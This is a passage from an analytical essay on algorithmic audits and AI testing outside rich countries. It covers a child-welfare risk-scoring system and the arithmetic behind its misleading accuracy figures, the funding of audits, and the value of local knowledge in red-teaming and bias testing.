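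Much of their evidence comes from their own work at Eticas, which sells audits and also has a nonprofit foundation. Two of its three audits remain unpublished, so outsiders can't check the findings. From this work, Galdon Clavell and Magaard identify four recurring faults. The clearest examples come from a system in a Latin American country, which they don't name, that scored 3.9 million children for risk:

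| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| The system predicts something other than what its operators claim | It was meant to find children whose rights were at risk, but predicted which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families |
| The headline measure of performance misleads | A score of 0.94 hid the fact that the system missed about a quarter of the children who were later separated |
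| The system scores people unlike anyone in its training data | Developers left out 16- and 17-year-olds during training, but the system scored them every month |
| Bias survives the removal of sensitive data | Indigenous children got higher risk scores although the model had no data on who was Indigenous |

The developers considered five possible targets and chose separation because the model could predict it best. But many children suffer serious abuse without entering such a programme, often because the authorities don't know about them. The system therefore directed attention to children who resembled past cases.

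The claim that these four faults recur is weaker than it sounds, because the main example of each comes from the same system. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard's other audits found related problems. Robot Laura, which warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse, was much less reliable for young women. Among flagged patients aged 18 to 39, its prediction was right for 67.9% of the men but only 39.3% of the women. It also missed deterioration more often in young women.

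### How an accurate system can be mostly wrong

The child-welfare system shows why a rare event makes accuracy misleading. About 3 in every 1,000 children were later separated from their families. The system flagged the 5% with the highest scores, and these included 73% of the children who were later separated. For 100,000 children, that means:

| | Later separated | Not separated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
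| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all children whom the system classified correctly:

(219 + 94,919) / 100,000 = 95.1%

The share of flagged children who were later separated is much smaller:

219 / 5,000 = 4.4%

The system classified 95% of all children correctly, but nearly 96% of those it flagged were false positives. Its overall accuracy was high mostly because few children were ever likely to be separated, so even a useless system that flagged nobody would be 99.7% accurate.

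The published figure of 0.94 means that, given one child who was later separated and one who wasn't, the system would give the first a higher score 94% of the time. A caseworker who misreads this as "94% accurate" might ignore a child the system didn't flag, and it didn't flag 81 of the 300 children who were later separated.

The list can still be useful even though 96% of the flagged children were not later separated. Flagged children were about 15 times as likely to be separated as children in general, so the list might help a ministry decide which families to offer a visit or financial support. Some of the other flagged families may also need help. But if a flag led to an investigation, the authorities would investigate nearly 22 other children for every one who was later separated. Whether the system is acceptable depends on what caseworkers do with the list, which accuracy scores don't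 measure.

### Is money what is missing?

Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are rare because nobody with power over these systems has to pay for one. They say the methods already exist and cost little. Eticas assessed thirteen systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with small teams, and found practical improvements for all of them. Each project took place because a development bank, aid agency or UN programme chose to fund it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that if funders made independent evaluation a condition of their grants and loans, people would train as auditors to meet the demand. American securities law created a similar demand for financial auditors in the 1930s.

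This argument suits people who sell audits, and Galdon Clavell is also president of an association of algorithmic auditors, so it needs checking. Some of their own cases suggest that money isn't enough. Eticas had funding and broad access to data for the child-welfare audit, but the institutions that commissioned it never published the report. Amnesty International could afford to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but didn't get access to it. New York law requires annual audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5% of the employers it covers published one.

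Auditing skill is also scarcer than the argument implies. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that Eticas can work cheaply because it learned where to look from several hundred earlier audits. A new team in Kampala could use its published methods but wouldn't have that experience, and the shortage of senior supervisors in AI safety suggests that training such teams takes time. Steady funding would probably help build the skill, but only after several years.

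They want funders not only to provide money but also to write publication into the contract before anyone knows the results, which might have prevented the child-welfare report from disappearing. Funders could also require access to data. But they can set these terms only for systems they pay for. If a government builds a system from its own budget, a law, a court or the government's purchasing rules would have to require publication and data access.

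### What local knowledge adds

Shrestha and colleagues worry that methods for reducing bias won't work everywhere, because researchers in a few countries develop most of them. They cite their earlier work in Nepal, which found forms of model bias that tests from elsewhere could miss. That finding supports testing in more places, but their count of papers can't show whether local researchers are needed for the tests.

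The most direct comparison comes from *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), a test of image generators run with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two Indian states. Over 12 weeks, 524 people submitted about 26,000 harmful images with the requests that produced them. Rastogi and colleagues compared these with 3,025 examples from an earlier online challenge open to people anywhere. The local collections were far more varied in culture and language, and included harms that existing safety categories did not cover. For example, some participants in a workshop in Nigeria, where people associate cats with witchcraft, objected to an image of a cat's eye that a tester in California would probably consider harmless.

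The comparison with the online challenge isn't quite fair, because the university participants attended workshops and got regular feedback that encouraged them to draw on local life. Some of the extra variety must come from that guidance. But an outsider given the same guidance still wouldn't have known what a cat's eye means in Kano.

Most of the paper's authors work for Google, mainly at Google DeepMind. The study depended on local knowledge, but local institutions didn't have to lead it. The participants and their supervisors received an average of $120 to $150 each, and the harms they found went into a dataset run by a company abroad. This arrangement might satisfy a funder who cares only about finding faults, but it does much less for someone who wants the people in Kano to choose the next research question.

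Local knowledge also mattered in the institutes' joint test. A Canadian team working on Cantonese noticed that one question about copyright made no sense for their target users, because T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Testers therefore need to know local law as well as local culture, and rich countries need local testers too.

Local organisations in Buenos Aires could go to court over the city's facial recognition system, an option few foreign researchers would have. Two of them, ODIA and CELS, challenged the system, which the police were allowed to use only to find people on a list of fugitives. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that court-ordered examinations found searches for more than 15,000 people who weren't on the list. A judge then declared the system unconstitutional.

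Finding other faults didn't require local knowledge. Anyone with the child-welfare data could have worked out that most flags were wrong, and the same calculation applies in Norway. Naphade and colleagues used requests that AI had written and translated, and found weaker safeguards in some models. The audits of face recognition in India only required adapting an American method, Gender Shades, to Indian faces.

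Local researchers may make the most difference by choosing what to test. LibTech India, for example, analysed tens of millions of wage payments under a public employment scheme and broke down the delays by caste. A foreign auditor could do the same analysis but might compare delays only by sex and religion. Researchers in India, Brazil and Cameroon led the work on mixed Hindi and English, on hate speech in Portuguese and on Yoruba. Teams elsewhere could have run many of these tests with enough help from native speakers, but people who use a language have more reason to start them.

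A better experiment would give local and foreign teams the same system, budget and access to data, and let some of the foreign teams hire local advisers. Independent judges would then compare the reported faults without knowing which team found each one. If the foreign teams with advisers did as well as the local teams, funders could find most faults by paying for advice. If they still missed serious problems, that would be strong evidence for building local research groups.
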